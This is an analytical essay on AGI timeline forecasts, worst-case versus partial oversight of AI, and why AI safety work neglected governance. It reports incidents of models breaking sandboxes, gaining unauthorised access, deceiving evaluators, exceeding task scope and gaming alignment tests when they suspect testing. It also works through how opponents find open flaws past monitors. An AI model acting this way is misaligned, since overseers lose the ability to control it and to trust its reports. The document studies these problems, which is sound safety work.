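*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, reviews the state of AGI forecasting. Prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. Some heads of leading laboratories expected it within one to four years. The largest survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but it dates from 2023, and small changes in wording can move such answers by 10 to 15 years. The review also found that forecasts by nearly every method had moved earlier, and that people in the same organisation with the same data still disagreed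 widely.

Since then, measurements have mostly favoured the shorter forecasts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year. Sarma and colleagues suggested that planners should revise their longer timelines once AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks. At this pace, the horizon would double again to about two working weeks in less than four months.

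The exact horizon is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that one plausible kind of error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date of any milestone by only about four months.

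A more serious doubt is that the tasks may not resemble real work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. If progress on real work followed the same trend with a lag, a 33-fold gap would mean a lag of about 18 months. Naam finds that task lengths in OpenAI's data are growing more slowly than the extrapolations, so the lag could be much longer.

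The best evidence about real research comes from METR's months-long study of one company, Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. The evaluators disclose in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, observes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

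Extrapolations can also be too cautious. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. By November, models had reached about a working week, well above her guess, but the comparison is loose because METR had added longer tasks by then.

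Informed people have drawn different conclusions from all this. Earlier this year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would probably have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's view changed because AI solved famous problems in mathematics even though it didn't seem able to ask deep new questions. Patel argues that AI companies need that ability even less than mathematicians do, because the companies mainly want to know whether a new training method works.

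In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI progress will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such an explosion by then above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems can keep making one another much better with a fixed supply of chips. Erdil doesn't think the evidence supports much confidence that they can. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives a probability between theirs, but for a nearer date. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows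 down.

Short timelines were once an extreme assumption but are now closer to the middle of expert opinion. A few well-known forecasters are not a representative sample, and a survey as large as the one from 2023 might still give a later median. But even a relative sceptic gives a 20% chance that AI will surpass human experts within three years, which is high enough to justify preparing for it without a worst-case rule. This also weakens the old complaint that worst-case planners in AI safety depend on implausible forecasts.

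It doesn't settle how much of the budget short timelines should get. AI could also arrive early without a sudden takeover. It could automate research in 2028 and people could still lose control gradually over the following decade, so evidence for an early date is only partial evidence for a sudden takeover, the most dangerous scenario. Even if that scenario's probability rose from 30% to 50% in the earlier example, work on the gradual failure would still do about 11 times as much good, as long as the chance of surviving a sudden takeover stayed at 2%.

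A researcher can combine the new probabilities with Taylor and MacAskill's ratios by treating arrival before 2029, as a rough simplification, as their 2027 scenario and any later arrival as their 2035 scenario. If Kokotajlo's estimate is taken as 50%, planning for the early date makes sense if the work would remove at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much risk in the early scenario as in the later one. With Erdil's 20%, it would have to remove about five to six times as much. An experienced researcher who can start immediately might meet either threshold, but a foundation that needs two years to hire staff and choose its grants would struggle to meet even the lower one.

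## Deciding when partial oversight is worth having

An experienced researcher who can start immediately could reduce risk within months by improving testing and monitoring, but may consider that work wasted effort if they are planning for far superhuman AI. Whether they are wrong to dismiss it depends on why they assume the worst case.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

Shlegeris wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* after noticing that he had confused two of the reasons people give for pessimistic assumptions. One reason on his list is leverage, since extra work may change the outcome more in worse worlds. The others are:

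- An opponent may be searching for flaws. If ten clever people check the plans of a misaligned AI, it will probably think of something harmful that they miss.
- Most of the available options may be bad. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training can lead to a deceptive AI by more paths than to a reliably well-behaved one. They didn't claim that training aims at deception.
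- Researchers may want a general solution. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that keeps messages private under that assumption also works in milder conditions.
- Many unlikely faults can add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will join the team that labels an AI's training data, but he thinks there are probably 100 scenarios as plausible as that one.
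- People tend to be too optimistic about their plans.

One reader complained that Shlegeris's post was a list with no clear connecting theme. Mary Phuong supplied one by asking when people should believe that things will go badly, and when they should work on the cases where things go badly, regardless of how likely those cases are.

The reasons lead to different replies when somebody calls a scenario far-fetched. Shlegeris suggests the first four replies below, and the fifth follows from the same logic.

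| Reason | Reply to "that's far-fetched" | Phuong's question |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent is searching | It would be a strange accident, but something is looking for it | What to believe |
| Most options are bad | It is about as likely as I say, so let's argue about the odds | What to believe |
| The solution should be general | Perhaps, but a solution to this case should work in milder ones | Where to work |
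| Unlikely faults add up | This one probably won't happen, but there are many like it | Where to work |
| People are too optimistic | Plans like this usually go worse than their authors expect | What to believe |

People undervalue oversight when they mistake an assumption chosen to guide research for a prediction. For example, researchers designing one training method assume they have no tools for reading a model's internal workings. They expect to have some, but want a method that doesn't rely on them. A funder who took the assumption as a prediction would stop paying for the tools.

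Some of these reasons favour partial work. Suppose an AI project has 100 independent faults, each with a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 39%. Fixing half of the faults lowers it to 22%.

### Opponents and accidents

Suppose the safeguards around an AI system had 1,000 flaws, and engineers have fixed 990 of them. A capable opponent searches until it finds one of the remaining ten, so the fixes help very little. But if a process hits flaws at random, the fixes stop it 99% of the time.

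Shlegeris had been mixing up these two cases. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its score. This procedure can produce a dangerous model, but it isn't aimed at producing one. Shlegeris reasons that if half of the models it might find were aligned, people would have a 50% chance of surviving. The risk from training therefore depends on how common dangerous models are, and a change that makes them ten times rarer is worth a lot even if some remain possible.

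A misaligned model that is already running can search for flaws. Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky is basically right about this case, and that people need systems they can strongly argue are infallible. A capable misaligned model can also search for flaws before its training ends, so blocking only some of the ways it could get through training doesn't achieve much. The procedure that produces models fits the random case, but some of the models it might produce would act as opponents.

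The value of closing only some flaws depends on whether failures are random or caused by an opponent. If engineers have closed 900 of a system's 1,000 flaws, spending the rest of their budget to close 90 more cuts the random failure rate from 10% to 1%. Against an opponent that always finds an open flaw, closing those 90 doesn't help unless they also close the last ten.

Few real opponents are that good, though, and most have to try things. The chance of finding at least one of the ten open flaws depends on how many of the 1,000 an opponent can try:

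| Different flaws tried | Chance of finding an open one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 500 | More than 99.9% |

Partial oversight can therefore work by limiting the number of tries. Suppose a monitor notices only one blocked attempt in ten, but staff shut the system down whenever it does. An opponent choosing flaws at random then has about a 9% chance of ever succeeding. If the monitor notices half of the blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 2%. These figures hold only if the opponent can't tell which flaws are open without trying them and somebody acts on the alarm. A far superhuman system might be able to tell in advance, and staff could fail to act.

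A safeguard that stops 99% of random failures can still leave more risk than that figure suggests. If 100 such failures occur, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. Partial protection is enough when people can repair the damage or when failures are rare, but a widely used AI system has many chances to fail.

### Research by counterexample

The wish for a general solution has led to a research method, which Paul Christiano described in *My research methodology* (2021). He calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He looks for a training method that can compete with ordinary ones and for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in such an AI. He proposes a method, tries to think of a failure story, and changes or replaces the method if he finds one.

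In the first of his three examples, an AI predicts what its cameras would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI chooses plans whose videos they would rate highly. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do, so it may choose a plan that looks good on video while things go badly off camera.

In the second proposal, AI assistants point out consequences that the raters have missed. But the main AI may have learned facts about the world through a process too complex for any assistant to break into pieces and check. If so, a company would have to either ignore that knowledge and fall behind its competitors or trust it without anyone being able to examine it.

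The third proposal is to search only for models of the world that people can understand. Christiano imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms, leaving people with no way to connect the atoms to anything they care about. He then noticed a mistake in this story: a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer. That didn't rule out a less extreme version, in which the AI thinks in simple but alien terms, so he went back to improving the proposal.

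The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, framed this difficulty as a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. An AI that can predict events off camera has information about them. The task is to get it to report that information truthfully. One proposal is to train the AI on questions that people can answer and hope that it stays truthful on the others. The counterexample is an AI that learns to give whatever answer a person would believe. It gets the same score in training, but it misleads people on the questions they can't answer themselves, where they most need help.

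The method is quick because thinking of one failure is easier than finding out how an algorithm behaves in practice. It also doesn't require forecasting what AI will be like. Christiano gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which he couldn't tell a plausible failure story. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experiments would matter. Even if the theory succeeded, he expected practical work to need orders of magnitude more investment. So he didn't treat his worst-case assumption as a guide to the field's whole budget.

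ARC has not solved the problem, and it reports that its agenda has changed a good deal over about 15 months, largely because of an idea called the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, describes the principle as a conjecture that anything people can estimate by running a system on random inputs, they can estimate at least as well by analysing how the system works. This would help with rare failures. If a model does something terrible once in a million uses, 100,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of finding nothing.

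Christiano came back to lead ARC in 2026. His plan, described in *Returning to ARC*, is to explain why a trained network performs well, use the explanation to predict the network's behaviour in new conditions, and train on a score that takes those predictions into account. The plan depends on every regularity in a computation having an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. It also depends on the explanation being not much harder to find than the behaviour, which he gives less than even odds.

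The explanations would not be for people to read. An explanation of a chess program should predict how often it wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games, but it wouldn't teach anyone chess. To detect an attempted takeover, ARC would ask how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong. A commenter objected that examining a model's internals can't show whether it served someone's intentions, because that depends on the person and the situation. Asking about investigations avoids part of this objection, but Christiano accepts that it would miss a takeover no investigation could detect.

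ARC can't yet fully explain even very simple networks. Christiano gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. His 2021 estimate isn't directly comparable because it was about finding a strategy on paper. He also thinks that if the approach fails, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months, so this long shot would take unusually little time to test.

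### Whether partial methods break down

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argued in 2022 that partial methods would fail just when people needed them. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky relied largely on the single-try argument, that lessons from weak systems may not hold for dangerous ones. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicted that an AI's abilities would at some point carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour would.

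A common answer is that people can use partly overseen AI systems to do the remaining safety research. Soares also rejected this. According to *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, a summary he helped revise, he thinks that training an AI to do research good enough to matter would itself be dangerous by default. More recently, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* makes the narrower point that researchers have dealt in practice with only the easy version of one problem, the harmful personas that models pick up in training.

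In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Even people who are optimistic about monitoring usually expect it to fail once an AI's actions are so complicated that people can't recognise a harmful one when somebody points it out. Nobody knows when that will be, and several methods could fail together.

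That last possibility matters a lot to anyone relying on several layers of protection. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If they fail independently, only 0.1% of harmful actions get past all three. But suppose half of each monitor's misses are the same 5% of harmful actions, which all three miss because those actions are beyond human understanding. If the other misses are independent, just over 5% get past all three, about 50 times as many. A fourth monitor of the same kind would hardly help, but a different kind of safeguard might.

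Supporters of partial methods reply that these methods provide time and evidence. Christiano agrees that they provide time, but probably months or years rather than decades. He expects that time to be chaotic, with people occupied by immediate threats and AI systems still producing poor conceptual research. Extra time is therefore worth more if somebody has prepared a way to use it, which is his main argument for funding ARC now.

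He is less hopeful about the evidence. He doubts that watching current methods fail will inspire better ones, since an AI that hacks a company to get a higher score and an AI that tries to overthrow a government could differ mainly in ability. But he accepts that detecting misalignment could motivate developers to do more about it and provide a basis for regulation, even if researchers learn nothing new from it.

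Partial work could still reduce risk if Christiano's 20–30% estimate is right. In the other 70–80% of cases, existing methods could in principle keep working, but he thinks AI could still take over because developers use them badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that existing methods break down in 25% of cases and half of those end in takeover, while a tenth of the remaining cases end in takeover because developers use the methods badly. The first group contributes 12.5 percentage points of risk and the second 7.5, for a total of 20%. In Christiano's example, ARC cuts total risk from 20% to 19.6%. A project of similar size would do as much good if it removed just over 5% of the risk in the second group.

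That seems achievable, since Christiano says developers could push existing methods much harder. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like his.

A commenter on his post was much more doubtful, arguing that most of what people call alignment research is rewarding models in training for vaguely good behaviour. As far as the commenter could tell, the recent cybersecurity incidents occurred at roughly similar rates in all models, although companies had invested very different amounts in alignment. If so, the companies got less for their money than they hoped, perhaps because they spent it badly or because the methods don't work. Only the second explanation supports giving up on partial oversight.

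In the same exchange, Christiano says the large majority of current alignment research is incremental work that tries to shape how models behave in new situations, prevent harmful behaviour, or detect misalignment. He thinks the safety community now undervalues ambitious theory. A funder who moves money from theory to monitoring, believing that worst-case assumptions have led researchers to neglect incremental work, could therefore be correcting a bias that no longer exists.

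### What companies will do anyway

Some oversight work would happen without outside help, so funding it is less valuable. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), Shlegeris argues that how much of this work would happen anyway depends on how fast takeoff is. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so people already worried about catastrophe have to do most of the research themselves. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI systems misbehave first, and companies fix the problems because they want products that work.

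Shlegeris describes outsiders in a slow takeoff as being in "a weird collaboration across time" with a larger number of company researchers, who may not be cautious enough. The outsiders have to predict what those researchers will find obvious and work on the rest. Shlegeris once thought the industry would not come up with some ideas on its own, such as having AI systems help people judge other AI systems. He came to think that companies would routinely use simple versions, though perhaps without pushing the ideas to their limits.

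If a foundation pays for a monitoring tool that a company would have built six months later, the foundation has bought six months of monitoring. That could still be valuable if those months are dangerous, but a tool that no company would have built may be worth more, even if it is less impressive.

The events of 2026 fit this prediction fairly well, except that companies did some of the obvious work late. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger training runs for longer while it set stricter requirements. For its GPT-6 Astra model, it began monitoring everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and added an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

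Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests that ran without the usual safeguards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this to poor operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in the documents it publishes with new models, so outsiders might have helped more by checking whether anyone was fixing them than by trying to discover them.

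Companies may also improve what customers notice while something less visible gets worse. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model follows safety restrictions more often than its predecessor, but that monitors can rely less on its written reasoning. Routine maintenance may also suffer. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the automatic filters that guard against chemical and biological misuse.

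### Tests that changed a decision

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception, and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of whether it stayed within the authorised scope of a task and how it reported what it had done.

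This is good evidence that an imperfect test can be worth having. OpenAI gave up a planned release because it saw that the model was worse than the last one, and nobody had to prove what the model would do at far superhuman ability. The delay was short, and Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. We also can't learn much from this case about a model that deceives people well enough to pass.

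Anthropic deliberately weakens a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) to test whether its models will use credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This improvement is hard to interpret because Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

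Suppose Mythos 5.2 behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and otherwise behaves as badly as Mythos 5 did. By a rough calculation, suspicion alone would explain the whole fall if the model suspected a test in about 92% of scenarios. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

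The institute used a different test, and a model that considers the possibility may not act on it. Some evidence also suggests that the improvement is real. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3%, almost the same as Mythos 5.2, although it presumably voiced suspicion less often. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from these figures how much of the fall would carry over to ordinary use.

Training can cause a similar problem even without suspicion. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to know whether companies have taught their models to game the alignment tests. Suppose half of the models a company might produce are misaligned, and a test passes every aligned model but only 10% of the misaligned ones. A model that passes then has a 9% chance of being misaligned. If the company trains its models on the test until 80% of the misaligned ones pass, without changing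 their goals, that chance rises to 44%. The overall pass rate rises from 55% to 90%, but the test becomes much less informative.

Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some tests out of training and by examining ordinary use, which looks less like a test. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agreed that the risk from an earlier Claude model was very low, partly because people had already used it for weeks without a serious incident. Such a record is better evidence against accidents than against deliberate sabotage, since a misaligned system could wait before causing harm.

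### Safety that depends on weakness

Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with Anthropic that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, but their reasons should worry anyone who hopes to rely on oversight. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already gave the models' limited abilities as one reason for agreeing. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

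Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, again agreed that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly light and relied on the company's internal report, so closer inspection could lead to a more or less favorable assessment.

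Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive very unlikely, but concedes that if a model did have it, the company would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. It also acknowledges that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, that their abilities could change suddenly with scale, and that they may notice tests more often than it thinks.

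Safety that depends on weak models won't last if the models keep improving at their current pace. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Supporters of worst-case planning can fairly say that partial oversight has not yet had to hold back a system able to cause a catastrophe, though supporters of partial oversight can reply that it needs to improve before such a system exists.

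In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz says the disagreement depends on how hard the problems are. If they are hard but within reach of Anthropic's approach, the company mainly needs to run its operations better, which seems feasible. If they are much harder than that, the outlook looks grim for every developer. The 2026 incidents are strong evidence that operations need work, but they don't show how hard the problems are. A funder who is unsure has good reason to pay for both better oversight and some research that would still be useful if oversight failed.

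Partial oversight can also do harm if it encourages people to take more risks. Suppose a company plans to use an AI system for ten risky jobs, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. A monitor that prevents half of the disasters cuts the total risk from about 1% to 0.5%. But if the company feels safe enough with the monitor to use the system for 30 such jobs, the total rises to about 1.5%. Before paying for a monitor, a funder should therefore ask which uses or releases the company has agreed to stop if the monitor raises an alarm, and who outside the company would know if the company continued anyway.

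## Checking whether governance was left out

If a company ignores its own alarm, usually only a regulator, a court or a contract can make it stop. Critics say that AI safety researchers neglected such institutions for years because they were picturing a fast takeoff. To test this, we have to find out how little governance work people did and why.

### How a fast takeoff could crowd out policy

In a fast takeoff, no parliament could react in time, so the outcome might depend entirely on whether the leading project's system was safe, which is a technical problem. A planner who was sure of a fast takeoff might therefore put the whole budget into technical research.

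Yudkowsky (2008) made a similar argument in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs one group with enough talent and money, a majoritarian strategy needs most people, and a unanimous strategy fails if anyone refuses. He thought laws might be enough if no single AI project could cause a global catastrophe. They could require researchers to publish their safety methods, for example, and a few cheats wouldn't matter much. But if an AI's intelligence can jump suddenly, the first system to make the jump could determine everyone's future, so a single cheat could cause a catastrophe. He concluded that somebody had to build a safe AI first. That would be extremely difficult, but only one group had to succeed, and he thought raising a hundred million dollars was vastly easier than bringing about global political change.

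Yudkowsky expected such a jump, but he argued that if it never came, researchers could switch to making most AI systems safe, and their technical work would still be useful. Plans made for slow progress would fail catastrophically if the jump did come. This is a good defence of the research, but it overlooks how long the switch would take to prepare. In the same chapter he warned that political movements need decades, enormous effort and some luck. Researchers who did only technical work until they knew takeoff was slow would not have a political movement ready when they needed one.

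Belief in a fast takeoff clearly shaped some people's priorities. Addison (2021) wrote in *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?* of believing for years in a fast takeoff that would leave one project dominant. The priorities that followed from this belief began with making the top laboratories care about safety and solving the technical problem as rigorously as possible. Addison later came to half believe in a slow takeoff with many powerful projects, and had "much less idea what to do" about it.

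But a fast takeoff can also be a reason to work on governance. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute pointed out that developers who think they are in a winner-take-all race have a strong incentive to cut corners. The faster they expect takeoff to be, the more winner-take-all the race seems to them, and laws and agreements are among the few things that could weaken that incentive.

MIRI's early papers contain both attitudes. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) warned that AI might become superintelligent before policymakers could develop adequate safety measures, and they named safe design as the institute's primary approach. But they also listed international cooperation among the topics worth studying. They doubted that a restrictive global treaty would work because AI's benefits and competitive advantages would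 make it hard to enforce, an objection that could hold however fast AI develops. *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) summarises a study MIRI commissioned on how policymakers had handled comparable events. MIRI had therefore thought about policy, but by its own later account it spent most of its time on technical research and on outreach to people who might do more of that research.

### The reasons people gave

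Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the best first-hand account of the neglect. She wrote that people worried about extinction had "dismissed and ignored" strategies for actively slowing AI down. In her telling, they spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, gave up because it was too hard, and then rejected a slowdown because coordinating so many people seemed too ambitious. She had heard many reasons, including these:

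- A slowdown would mostly affect the United States and the more careful companies, so reckless developers would win the race.
- Worldwide coordination is hopeless.
- Campaigning for a slowdown would betray friends at AI companies, whose goodwill helps safety.
- Regulators don't understand advanced AI well enough to regulate it.
- A delay would only postpone everyone's death by a few years.

Fast takeoff is not on Grace's list of reasons, though it may lie behind some of them. She quoted Yudkowsky's view that if the careful companies held back, a less careful one would destroy the world perhaps a year later. This resembles his 2008 argument about the single cheat, and it assumes nobody could contain what the cheat built. Grace also suspected that people habitually treat every force as either zero or unlimited, so that a regulation seems worthless unless it stops every dangerous project. She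 called this a weak guess and possibly unfair. If she was right, the same habit makes partial oversight look useless to people who plan for an unbeatable opponent.

Grace's essay is good evidence that one community neglected one important policy, slowing AI down, but the critics usually claim more than that. Grace admits that she knew only one corner of a large community, and that things might have been different in Washington. She also noticed that people took care not to speed AI up, and that some were planning to coordinate later. Slowing AI is only one part of governance, and someone could oppose it and still want safety standards or incident reporting. GovAI, a research centre, had been working on AI governance since 2016.

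### What the staff numbers show

In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had the equivalent of about 300 full-time technical staff and 100 non-technical staff, who worked on governance, advocacy, forecasting and similar work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives estimates of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff for 2025. Taken at face value, these estimates mean the non-technical share rose from 25% to 45% in three years.

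The earlier split is doubtful, however. Going from 100 people to 500 in three years would mean growth of about 71% a year. The 2025 analysis puts the growth of non-technical staff at roughly 30% a year, which would imply about 230 people in 2022. The analysis also covers more organisations than the old one, and many of the additions already existed in 2022. We can add up the listed staff of every organisation founded by then, as though none had grown since:

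| | Technical | Other | Share that is not technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, original estimate | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| 2022, rebuilt from the 2025 list | 386 | 294 | 43% |
| 2025 | 604 | 500 | 45% |

The rebuilt figures are probably too high because they are based on the assumption that organisations stayed the same size, when most grow. McAleese conceded that this assumption had inflated the technical total for 2015, after a reader who was around then remembered at most 30 people, compared with the estimate of about 50. But the assumption inflates both the technical and non-technical totals, so the non-technical share in 2022 may have been well above a quarter.

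McAleese guessed each organisation's count intuitively after consulting team pages, LinkedIn and publications. The counts miss people who work on safety part-time or at organisations that don't use the label, and they don't measure money or influence. The non-technical total for 2025 includes 75 people at the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, which governments set up in 2023 and 2024. That part of the total reflects government decisions rather than how the field divided its own effort.

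Even 300 people working on governance is very few for a problem that every large government may have to deal with, so one more would probably have helped a lot. But 300 or 400 technical researchers is also very few, so the figures are only weak evidence that the field neglected governance in favour of research, although they are strong evidence that the world neglected AI safety.

The counts also can't show why, because they don't record what anyone believed about takeoff. Better evidence would compare people with similar skills in the same year, to see whether those who expected a fast takeoff did less governance work. The only clue in the counts is that the number of non-technical staff began to grow faster around 2023, soon after ChatGPT made AI a public issue. This suggests that public attention mattered more than beliefs about takeoff, although some people, including Addison, had also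 changed their minds about takeoff by then.

### Other explanations

Many people feared losing a race, and Grace examined that fear with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build advanced AI. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. If anyone builds, there is a probability d that both players lose everything, which costs them 10 units each. The expected payoff from building alone is

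10(1 − d) − 10d − 1 = 9 − 20d

If neither player builds, both get zero. So if the other player holds back, building is the better choice only when d is below 45%. If the other player builds, it is the better choice when d is below 90%, because holding back would mean a certain loss of 10 units. Grace sets d at 50%, so each player should do whatever the other does. The numbers are invented, and real players would care about more than wealth. But the game illustrates that the people most convinced of disaster have the least reason to race. Fear of losing may have persuaded moderates to oppose a slowdown, but it is a poor reason for someone who puts the danger above 90% to oppose one.

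Others distrusted governments. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, who thought that regulation to slow AI would fail because nearly everyone likes new technology and the jobs it creates. He also thought that trying would turn AI researchers against the safety community. Grace answers that even ill-informed regulation is good at slowing things down. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. This is good evidence that governments can slow a technology, but it gives little reason to trust them to design a good law.

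The founders' backgrounds probably mattered too. According to MIRI's account of its history, Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to making AI safe around 2003. People who set out to build AI and then find a flaw in the plan will naturally try to fix the AI, whatever they think about takeoff.

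Finally, policy proposals may have had no audience before 2023. MIRI says it was surprised by how many non-specialists responded reasonably to Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* that year. But Grace wrote in 2022 that she had never had trouble discussing the danger with strangers, including taxi drivers and a makeup artist. She suspected that the most stubborn sceptics were intellectuals close to the field. If she was right, part of the audience already existed, and the field had spent too little time looking for it.

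These explanations overlap, and we can't test what would have happened without one of them. Expecting a fast takeoff probably made neglecting governance easier to defend, but the belief that politics was hopeless seems to have done more to cause the neglect. MIRI changed course when it came to see politics as slightly less hopeless, though it was no less afraid of the worst case.

### The pessimists who turned to policy

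In 2020, MIRI said that the research programme it had begun three years earlier had largely failed. In 2023 it made policy and communications its main work. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it did so because it had become more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop the most advanced AI development for a very long time. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) describes the aim as convincing the major powers to shut down such development worldwide.

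MIRI wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can keep it away from malicious or careless users. If governments won't agree yet, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

This is a serious problem for anyone who blames worst-case planning for the neglect of governance. MIRI still thought that rushing ahead would very likely cause human extinction, and the release of GPT-4 had made some of its staff more pessimistic. It thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. People who plan for the worst case neglect governance only if they also believe that governance can't change the worst case.

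One member of staff dissented from the change, arguing that MIRI was better at research and should use it to develop safety standards for regulators and AI lab leaders. A reader of the announcement predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical work. A worst-case planner can also neglect some kinds of governance while funding others. Duleba writes that only a worldwide shutdown will prevent disaster, and a funder who believes this has little reason to pay for incident reporting or better courts.

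### Governance before a fast takeoff

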